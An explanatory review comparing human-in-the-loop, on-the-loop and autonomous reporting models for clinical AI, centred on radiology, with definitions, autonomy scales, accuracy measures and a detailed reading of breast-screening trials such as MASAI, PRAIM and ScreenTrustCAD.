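# Human oversight of clinical AI: clinician review of every case, supervision of the system, and autonomous reporting compared

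## The three oversight models and how to tell them apart

Clinical AI is software that takes in data about a patient, very often a medical image, and produces something a clinician would otherwise have to, such as a mark on a suspicious spot, a risk score, a diagnosis or a written report. Most of what researchers know about sharing clinical work with this software comes from radiology. A large part comes from breast screening, in which women without symptoms have regular breast X-rays (mammograms), and another large part from chest X-rays, which doctors order for anything from investigating a lingering cough to checking the position of a feeding tube.

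A hospital that installs clinical AI has to decide what checks apply before the software's output affects a patient. With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews and decides each case before any AI result takes effect. With a human on the loop, some AI results take effect without case-by-case approval, while named people monitor the system's performance and can stop it. In autonomous reporting, the AI issues a clinical result that takes effect without a clinician reviewing it first.

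A result takes effect when someone or something acts on it, for example when the all-clear letter goes out, the family doctor tells the patient that his lungs look fine, or a pump changes an insulin dose. Timing is therefore part of the definition. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray a week after the patient went home has checked the software's work, but she was not in the loop for that patient.

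Three questions distinguish most deployments: whether a clinician sees the case before the result takes effect, who can intervene, and whether those people watch single cases or the whole system. In an in-the-loop deployment, a clinician sees every case and can reject the software's output. In an on-the-loop deployment, some results take effect without a clinician seeing the case, and the people who can intervene monitor rates, trends and samples. They can pause the software or change its settings.

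The term "autonomous reporting" specifies only that no clinician sees the case, and leaves the other two questions open. It therefore overlaps with the on-the-loop model, since every on-the-loop system issues some autonomous reports, but a hospital could in principle issue them with nobody watching the system. People who treat autonomous reporting as a separate model usually mean software that finalizes abnormal results as well as normal ones.

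### One chest X-ray through each model

For example, a family doctor might send a 58-year-old man for a chest X-ray because he has coughed for a month. The AI scores the image from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of disease. The hospital has set the operating point, the score at which the AI calls a case abnormal, at 20. This image scores 6, so the AI calls it normal, but the man has a small tumour behind the shadow of the heart.

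With a human in the loop, the image appears on a radiologist's worklist with the software's score beside it. She interprets the image and signs a report, which goes to the family doctor. If she sees the tumour the software missed, she overrules the software and the patient never learns of the error. If she misses it too, the error goes out in a report under her name. She can examine all of this one image, but she can't tell from it whether the software has missed the same kind of tumour in forty other patients since the spring.

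With a human on the loop, a score of 6 falls below the operating point, so the software issues a normal report and the family doctor has it within minutes. No radiologist opens the image, though one would have if the score had been 35. Each week, a named person checks the share of X-rays that the software calls normal, how the scores from each scanner are changing, and perhaps a sample of the unread images. That person will probably not save this patient, but may save later ones if the misses have a common cause that shows up in the numbers.

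*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) includes a graph of how supervisors might intervene. It follows one scanner week by week and measures how far the AI's outputs have moved from their pattern at the start of deployment, so the alarm doesn't depend on anyone knowing which individual results were wrong. A software update arrives in week 6, the measure crosses its alarm threshold in week 7, and in week 8 the supervisors trace the cause and roll the change back. The hospital stops using the AI while staff repair a fault in how the system prepares the images, and by week 10 the measure is back to normal.

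Under fully autonomous reporting, the man with the cough gets the same false all-clear as he did on the loop. The two models differ for the next patient, whose X-ray shows a collapsed lung. On the loop, that image would have gone to a radiologist. Here the software reports the collapsed lung without a radiologist, and the emergency doctor acts on the report. Someone may or may not be monitoring the system's performance.

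In all three versions a doctor talks to the patient, so a clinician is always involved. But the family doctor who receives the word "normal" has no independent view of the image. She can protect the patient by noticing that the result fits badly with a month of coughing, but she has not reviewed the reading. The chest radiologist Saurabh Jha would call this arrangement ordinary. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a debate at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in which Jha compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist re-verifies. He sees the X-ray as one data point, and the diagnosis as the job of the doctor who puts the data points together. The comparison works fairly well for a daily bedside film in intensive care, where Jha wants the software to report tube positions,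 how well the lungs are filling and whether there is a collapsed lung. It is weaker for the man with the cough, because the image may be the only evidence of the tumour that anyone will have for months.

### The working arrangements

Software can fill more roles in breast screening than in most of medicine, because many programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret the same mammogram and a third reader (an arbitrator) or a consensus conference settles their disagreements. Hospitals and researchers have tried the following arrangements.

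| Arrangement | What happens | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown during reading | The reader sees the AI's marks or score while interpreting the image | In the loop |
| AI shown after reading | The reader commits to a view first, then sees the AI's. In a safety net, an alert appears only if a clinician has called normal an examination that the AI rates highly suspicious | In the loop |
| Independent second reader | The AI's reading replaces that of one of the two human readers | In the loop, with one human reader fewer |
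| Triage to one or two readers | The AI score decides whether one person or two read the examination | In the loop |
| Unread normals | The AI reports some examinations as normal and no clinician reads them; clinicians read the rest | On the loop, provided that named people watch the system and can stop it |
| Full AI result | The AI issues normal and abnormal results alike | Autonomous reporting, and also on the loop if somebody supervises |

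The in-the-loop rows cover very different amounts of human work. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes two of the variants. In one, "AI as supporting reader", the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human; where they differ, a second human reads the mammogram. A simulation on more than 280,000 examinations suggested that this could remove up to 87% of second human readings. In the other, "AI as additional reader", the AI can only add to the human work. Two humans read every mammogram as usual, and the AI sends a case to an arbitrator only if it flags a woman whom both humans decided not to recall.

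An AI-assisted screening programme rightly counts as human in the loop whether one person or two read each woman's images, since a person decides before anything happens to her. But a programme that moves from two human readers to one has changed the care it gives, and the phrase "in the loop" doesn't show that change. One also has to ask how many people read the images, and whether they do so before or after seeing the software's result.

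### Why the labels mislead

"Triage" is the most confusing term. It generally means sorting examinations by AI score, which can change the order of reading, the number of readers, or whether anyone reads the examination at all. If it changes only the order, a radiologist still writes every report, and the worst consequence of a wrongly low score is that the report is late. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation in which AI ordering cut the average delay for critical chest X-ray findings from 11.2 to 2.7 days, and another in which the average delay fell but the longest wait could grow unless the designers added safeguards.

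Oxipit, which sells imaging AI, uses the same word differently, to mean taking clinically insignificant studies off the radiologist's worklist and moving them "into the preliminary or final report stage". That phrase covers two models, because a radiologist still has to review a preliminary report but not a final one. According to Oxipit, some vendors claim that autonomous reporting of chest X-rays without abnormalities could automate 15% to 40% of daily reports. A buyer would want to know whether that figure refers to preliminary or final reports.

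The term "filtering normals" has the same problem. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya told interviewers that they would like software to pick out the normal X-rays so that senior staff could concentrate on the difficult ones. In one version, junior radiologists check the normal X-rays, so a human still sees every X-ray.

The word "autonomous" also has more than one meaning. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator takes on the medical liability. Most other writers use the word only for what the software does and treat liability as a separate legal question. "In the loop" is used loosely as well. Jha said in the RSNA debate that radiologists do need to be in the loop, but not necessarily for every X-ray. Under the definitions used here, he was describing a human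 on the loop.

The models are also hard to tell apart because one product can fall under two of them on the same morning. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar propose, among other schemes, "case allocation", in which the AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and the rest get both. In their example, summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a screening system clears the normal results and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. If such a system reads mammograms, it has a human in the loop for those it flags but at best a human on the loop for those it clears. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes designing systems around the same split, with written criteria for which cases the software may settle alone. The trade publisher HLTH (2026)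 describes modern radiology departments using three modes of working side by side, often within one shift.

An oversight model describes the path a case takes, so a product can be called "in the loop" or "autonomous" only for specified cases.

### Where the terms come from, and the published scales

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the idea in the medical journal The BMJ, notes that the term comes from engineering. There, the loop is a cycle in which a system measures something, decides, acts, and measures again. A person in the loop is part of the cycle, which stops without them. A person on the loop supervises the cycle from outside while it runs. The paper adds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. "Human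 oversight" is also a legal term with its own meaning.

Venugopal and colleagues have since distinguished five arrangements: humans in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. They describe each as a trade-off between verification work on one side and autonomy and risk on the other. They favour on-the-loop supervision as the practical choice for high-stakes imaging.

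Human-factors researchers have long used an older, ten-point scale, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* applies to farm robots. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 4 the machine suggests an alternative that the person can ignore. At level 6 the machine gives the person a limited time to veto its decision before carrying it out, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. Level 6 is hard to place in any three-way division. A named person can stop the action, as in the loop, but if that person is busy or asleep, the action goes ahead and the result can take effect without anyone having decided the case. When the time for a veto runs out in this way, there is no human in the loop under the definition given above.

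Medicine mostly copied the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022), by Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, several of them employees of an imaging-AI company, sets out six levels. Up to level 2, no diagnosis is final without the radiologist's approval. At level 3, the software decides alone under predefined conditions, and a radiologist must be available to override it when those conditions fail. At level 4, the radiologist steps in only when the software flags a need for help, and at level 5 the software handles the case from image to report. The paper's account of level 5 nevertheless ends with a prediction that human radiologists will keep the final decision, as they do at level 2. Danielle Bitterman and colleagues have a similar five-level scale, which *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists as data presentation, clinical decision support,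 conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

The scale with the most practical weight in the United States is probably the one in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes with which American doctors report and bill their services, and the panel in charge revised the appendix in May 2026. Software is "assistive" if it supplies relevant data without deriving a score or a conclusion, "augmentative" if it derives a score or category but leaves the interpretation to a clinician, and "autonomous" if it produces a clinically meaningful interpretation by itself. Autonomous software then comes in three levels:

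- Level I recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a physician must use judgment to implement or reject it.
- Level II also recommends, but its action will go ahead unless somebody uses a reasonable opportunity to cancel it, for instance after an alert.
- Level III starts the treatment automatically and continues until a physician chooses to intervene, with physicians reviewing performance, typically over many interventions.

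Level I is therefore autonomous in the AMA's vocabulary and also has a human in the loop. The AMA's term describes whether the software reached an interpretation without help, while the loop terms describe what happens next. Anyone who sees "autonomous" on an American billing code and infers that no doctor approved the result may well be wrong. This mistake will become more common as AI codes multiply. Only one code with an AI classification existed in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

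These scales differ on the level at which a clinician no longer reviews each case. For Ghuwalewala and colleagues, the change comes between levels 2 and 3; on the AMA's scale, it comes within the autonomous category. The levels also show who decides but give little information about who is monitoring. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with medical robots, proposes separate entries for what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can run without input, and which human approves, overrides and answers for it, so that a single label cannot hide a difference in oversight. According to *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, Bitterman's group argued that risk depends on who monitors and responds, whether a back-up decision-maker is available, and the setting in which the software runs. These factors are close to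 the three questions above and are easier to apply across specialties than a number from 0 to 5.

### The measures of accuracy

Arguments about all of these arrangements rely on a few measures, one of which regularly makes bad software look good. Suppose that 10,000 women come for breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of those 60 women whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of the other 9,940 whom it clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who do not. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back for further tests.

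Broken software that calls every woman normal would be right about 9,940 out of 10,000, so its negative predictive value would be 99.4%, even though it would find none of the 60 women with cancer. The table compares it with a hypothetical but plausible reader who recalls 300 women, 48 of whom have cancer.

| Measure | Calls everyone normal | Recalls 300, finds 48 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 of 60 (0%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
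| Specificity | 9,940 of 9,940 (100%) | 9,688 of 9,940 (97.5%) |
| Positive predictive value | no flagged women to count | 48 of 300 (16%) |
| Negative predictive value | 9,940 of 10,000 (99.4%) | 9,688 of 9,700 (99.9%) |
| Recall rate | 0% | 3% |

The negative predictive value of useless software can be only half a percentage point below that of a decent reader. The same problem arises with normals that no one reads. If the AI sets aside half of the women as normal and 6 of the 60 cancers are among them, the negative predictive value for that group is 99.88%. If the half had been chosen by coin toss, about 30 cancers would be among them, and the value would be 99.4%. The share of all cancers that end up in the unread group is a more useful measure, because it is a tenth with the AI and half with the coin toss.

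Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. If the invented reader kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients were ill, its positive predictive value would rise from 16% to about 78%, and its negative predictive value would drop to just under 98%. A predictive value from a screening programme is therefore of very little use in an emergency department. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but they change with the operating point, the threshold at which the reader flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

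In real screening, nobody knows on the day that there are 60 cancers. Further tests show which of the women sent for them have cancer, but a tumour missed in the other women comes to light only when it causes symptoms or a later screen finds it. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. This count is the best available indicator of what a screening round missed, but it is imperfect. It includes some cancers that were too small to see at the screen or had not started, and it leaves out tumours that one round misses and the next finds.

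### Who argues for what

Support for having a clinician decide every case is strongest among professional bodies. These include the AMA, the American College of Physicians, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, whose draft guidance has radiologists continue to issue the report, and its Australian and New Zealand counterpart, RANZCR, in its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024). Researchers who study how radiologists and software divide their work, including Rajpurkar, Topol and Venugopal, tend to favour letting the software settle some cases within limits that people set and monitor. The case for software that works without a clinician comes mainly from people who expect it to become better than human doctors. For example, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) that a human who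 corrects the AI is likely to make its results worse.

Two of those co-authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health-AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, according to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026).

The camps disagree less about particular tasks than about principles. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology, including software that only identifies normal examinations, as AuntMinnie reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Five years later Warren Gefter, who spoke against autonomous chest X-ray reading in the debate with Jha, accepted that AI does well at identifying normal examinations and at tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce. Emanuel and his co-authors make one exception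 to their forecast, for radiology. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they hold that AI and humans still work best together in that field because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

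## A clinician reads every image, with AI as aid, sorter or second reader

Some of the largest studies of clinical AI come from breast screening programmes in which a radiologist still looks at every mammogram before the programme recalls or clears a woman.

### Why keep a reader on every image

The best argument for having a clinician read every image alongside AI is that people and software miss different cancers, so each can catch some of what the other overlooks. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. The study included only cases with such disagreement, so it shows what these cancers look like but not how common they are.

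The evidence is mixed on how often radiologists catch cancers that AI misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven retrospective studies of AI reading mammograms by itself. Most of them used Transpara, a commercial system that scores each examination up to 10 for suspicion of cancer. In a Swedish study of 9,581 women, an early version gave 5 or less to 7 of the 68 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Six of the seven appeared as a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, in a woman with dense breasts. In a Spanish study of 15,987 examinations, a later version gave 7 or less to 13 cancers, but all 13 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had also missed when they read the images. The overlap between AI's errors and radiologists' errors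 therefore seems to depend a good deal on the software version, the threshold and how long researchers follow the women.

Readers also have information that the software lacks. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, recalled 1,110 women in its AI group, 169 of them because they had reported a symptom such as a lump (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Earlier mammograms matter too, since a shadow unchanged for six years is less worrying than a new one. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, 12 of the 21 radiologists who answered a survey thought the AI was unreliable for women with earlier images.

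This second argument supports human reading only where there is context to use, and most women who come for screening have no symptoms. A programme could send every woman who reports a lump to a radiologist and still leave other women's images unread. The case for reading every image therefore rests mainly on the partly different errors that clinicians and AI make, and on researchers having tested this form of oversight in real screening programmes on a very large scale.

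### MASAI: one reader or two, depending on the score

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 opted out. Once a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each of the remaining 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading without AI. The women and the radiographers did not know which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did.

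In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The designers had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10, so nearly every woman in the group had a single human reader. The worklist also flagged the riskiest examinations, roughly one in a hundred, and the researchers told the readers to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

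The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. A radiologist first read the images with the marks hidden and then switched them on, but she could see the overall score from the start. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they showed the score deliberately, hoping to use the bias it creates. Readers who know that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high scores should help them miss fewer cancers. Readers who were unsure could refer a case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided.

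Hernström and colleagues reported the results at screening in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
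| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms, even though most women in the group had one human reader instead of two. Nobody timed the radiologists, so the reduction is measured in readings rather than hours. Lång and colleagues estimated that it came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

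The trial also gives some idea of what the readers contributed. They often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 examinations with the extra flag although they were instructed to recall almost all of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 already recalled, an increase of more than a third. Among the first 80,000 women, the readers recalled 189 of the 490 with the extra flag, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Their selection clearly had some merit, although only follow-up can show how many of the other 301 women also had cancer.

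Radiologists found few cancers in examinations with low AI scores. Lång and colleagues counted 244 screen-detected cancers in the AI group at that stage, of which 208 had a score of 10. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings. This figure is a strong argument for leaving low-scoring examinations unread, but it omits any cancer that the single reader also missed. One radiologist with AI did well against two without it, but MASAI had no group in which low-scoring examinations went unread, so the trial does not show how much the radiologist's reading of those examinations contributed.

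### What the interval cancers prove

A programme can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones, so MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. Given the saving in work, the researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, a margin that is open to argument.

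Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, hence the claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from roughly a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show a fall, because the interval includes 1.00, which means no difference.

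The group screened with AI support had 11 fewer interval cancers than the other group, with more than 50,000 women in each. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

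Others have been less careful. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases" and lists 12% fewer interval cancers as a finding. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, is equally enthusiastic about the trial but calls the reduction nonsignificant. The university also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). That difference is more suggestive, but the numbers are so small that it could still be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively.

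The improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been about to cause symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have dropped by about 76, but they dropped by 11.

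Chance aside, most of the extra finds must then be cancers that would have surfaced later, at the next screen or after it, or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding the first kind early may save a life, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. Both count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. The types of cancer that Hernström and colleagues describe are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of these additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (still confined to where they began), with no increase in the low-grade form that is most likely to stay harmless. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because women whose cancers the AI helped to find early should have fewer left to find.

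The result also comes from radiologists at a single centre in Malmö, using one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. MASAI did not test how well the approach would work in a programme with junior readers.

### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

PRAIM is larger than MASAI but less controlled. It followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The study kept this arrangement and didn't randomise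 anyone. For every examination, each radiologist chose between her usual viewing software and a viewer with built-in AI from the Berlin company Vara. A woman counted towards the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the Vara viewer, and for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group only one did.

The Vara viewer puts a "normal" tag on examinations that the AI rates as highly unsuspicious, which made up 59% of those in the AI group. The radiologist can see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. The viewer also has a safety net for the 1.5% of examinations that the AI rates as highly suspicious. If the radiologist calls one of these normal, an alert marks the suspicious spot, and the radiologist can then change the reading or dismiss the alert. The viewer shows no AI verdict for the remaining examinations.

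In the AI group, 3,959 examinations qualified for the safety net. Readers called 2,233 of them normal and so saw the alert. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since one reader's verdict triggers the alert and the other reader could have flagged the same woman. Still, the figures strongly suggest that two human readers miss some cancers.

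Overall, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The paper does not yet report interval cancers, so it does not show how many women benefited from the extra detections.

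All of these rates are estimates from a statistical model that had to correct for a large imbalance between the groups. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the Vara viewer, which lists them separately for quick reading, and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the Vara viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, and because its annotations did not display properly for colleagues who used other software at the consensus conference. This gave the comparison group a disproportionate share of difficult cases. The researchers learned of the habit during the study and had to replace their original analysis plan.

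The researchers therefore weighted the data so that the comparison rests mostly on women who had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given who read their images and whether the AI had tagged the images normal. Before weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. Weighting more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. This may well be the right correction, since pairs of readers differ in how readily they recall women. The researchers used simulations to choose the method, and a test with a placebo in place of the AI showed almost no effect, as it should. Still, a result that depends this much on adjustment deserves less trust than one from a randomised trial.

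Vara also appears among the authors' affiliations, and the company monitored the AI's predictions live during the study. However, the researchers have published the anonymised data and their code, so others can redo the analysis.

### Cancers among the examinations tagged normal

Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination the AI had tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a verdict and 99 seconds on one in the safety net. The study could not measure reading times in the comparison group. Sixteen seconds may be sensible for four images that are almost certainly clear, or it may be too short to find the rare cancer in examinations tagged normal.

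Eisemann and colleagues also simulated reporting the examinations tagged normal as normal without anyone reading them. In the simulation, the reading workload fell by 56.7% and recalls were 15% lower than in the comparison group. Cancer detection was 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, compared with 17.6% higher when every examination was read. The difference is small because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were among the examinations tagged normal.

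This is the most uncomfortable finding in PRAIM for anyone who wants a clinician to read every image, but it has limits as evidence. The researchers ran the analysis after the fact, and radiologists still read every woman's images in the study. Most of the advantage over the comparison group comes from the safety net and would remain whether or not anyone read the images the AI marked normal. The scenario also counts a cancer as lost only if a radiologist had found it. If radiologists were reading too fast and missing cancers that a careful look would have caught, those cancers are missing from both the actual count and the hypothetical one.

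The paper's counts allow a rough check on that. The AI also tagged examinations in the comparison group, but the radiologists there did not see the tags when they wrote their reports.

| Examinations tagged normal by the AI | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Biopsied | 82 (0.5 per 1,000) | 86 (0.8 per 1,000) |
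| Cancers found | 20 (12.9 per 100,000) | 25 (23.3 per 100,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these examinations, little more than half the 36 they would have found at the comparison group's rate.

The tag may have made the readers less careful through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. The 16-second readings fit this explanation. The recall figures fit it less well, because readers who had stopped looking should have recalled fewer of these women, but these readers recalled slightly more.

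Another explanation is selection. Radiologists chose their software for each examination, and an examination counted in the AI group only if a radiologist submitted the report from the Vara viewer. A reader who opened a "normal" examination, noticed something odd and switched to her old viewer for its better zoom could have moved that woman and her cancer into the comparison group. The two groups also differed in their readers and in the women's breast density, and nobody has adjusted these counts for any of this. Chance is a third possible explanation, because with 20 and 25 cancers a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.3 to 1.0.

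Interval cancer rates could show whether the tag made readers careless. If it did, women with a "normal" tag in the AI group should later have more interval cancers than similar women in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years.

### AI as one of the two readers

In MASAI and PRAIM, the radiologists could see the AI's result while they worked. The software can instead be used as an independent second reader. ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022, is the main prospective test of this approach. Two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. Because each mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

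One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). AI and one radiologist flagged more women than two radiologists did, but the consensus discussion, which took medical history into account, brought recalls down to 4% below the usual level. Diagnostic Imaging (2023) quotes the researchers' estimate that replacing one radiologist would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions per 100,000 women. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the added discussions would take less time than 8,000 readings.

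Two radiologists read every woman's images during the trial, so its results may not hold when one radiologist works with only the AI. People may read differently when they know that no colleague will read the same images. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the Karolinska Institute has since replaced one of the two radiologists with AI, in 2023, and the study's leader, Karin Dembrower, told a conference that the AI flagged more examinations while recalls went down. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

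*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI-assisted double reading was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and reading work fell by a third. In South Korea, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI can only add a safeguard. The AI-STREAM study there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises readers not to use the average, since the three studies addressed different questions. This advice is sound, because a gain over one unaided reader is little evidence that a programme with two readers can do without one.

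### How arbitration can discard the AI's finds

When the AI and a radiologist disagree, arbitrators decide, and at this step a screening programme can miss cancers that the AI has detected. Suppose the AI flags a faint asymmetry that a radiologist has passed as normal. The arbitrators see a mark and a score, but no explanation to weigh. They know that most such flags are false alarms, and the asymmetry looks like many harmless ones, so they would naturally clear the woman, and would usually be right.

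The ScreenTrustCAD panels behaved very much like this, on the figures in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

| Who had flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after discussion |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% |

A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI. Whether the panels were right depends on how well they could pick out the true cancers. If the AI alone flags 1,000 women, of whom 20 have cancer (these two numbers are invented), a panel that recalls 46 of them could find all 20, while a panel that picked at random would find about one, on average.

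In PRAIM, safety-net alerts were lost at two points. Readers dismissed 1,156 outright. They accepted 1,077, but those cases still had to pass the consensus conference, and about half did not lead to a recall. Nobody knows yet how many of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say the dismissals may have sensibly limited false alarms or may have been missed opportunities, and leave the question to the follow-up.

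In an experiment, by contrast, the researchers know beforehand which cases are cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is a reader study with many more cancers than a real programme would see. Its second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of these, the first reader had missed it too. In the other 13, the AI was the first reader and had correctly flagged the cancer, but the radiologist dismissed the finding. The missed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries.

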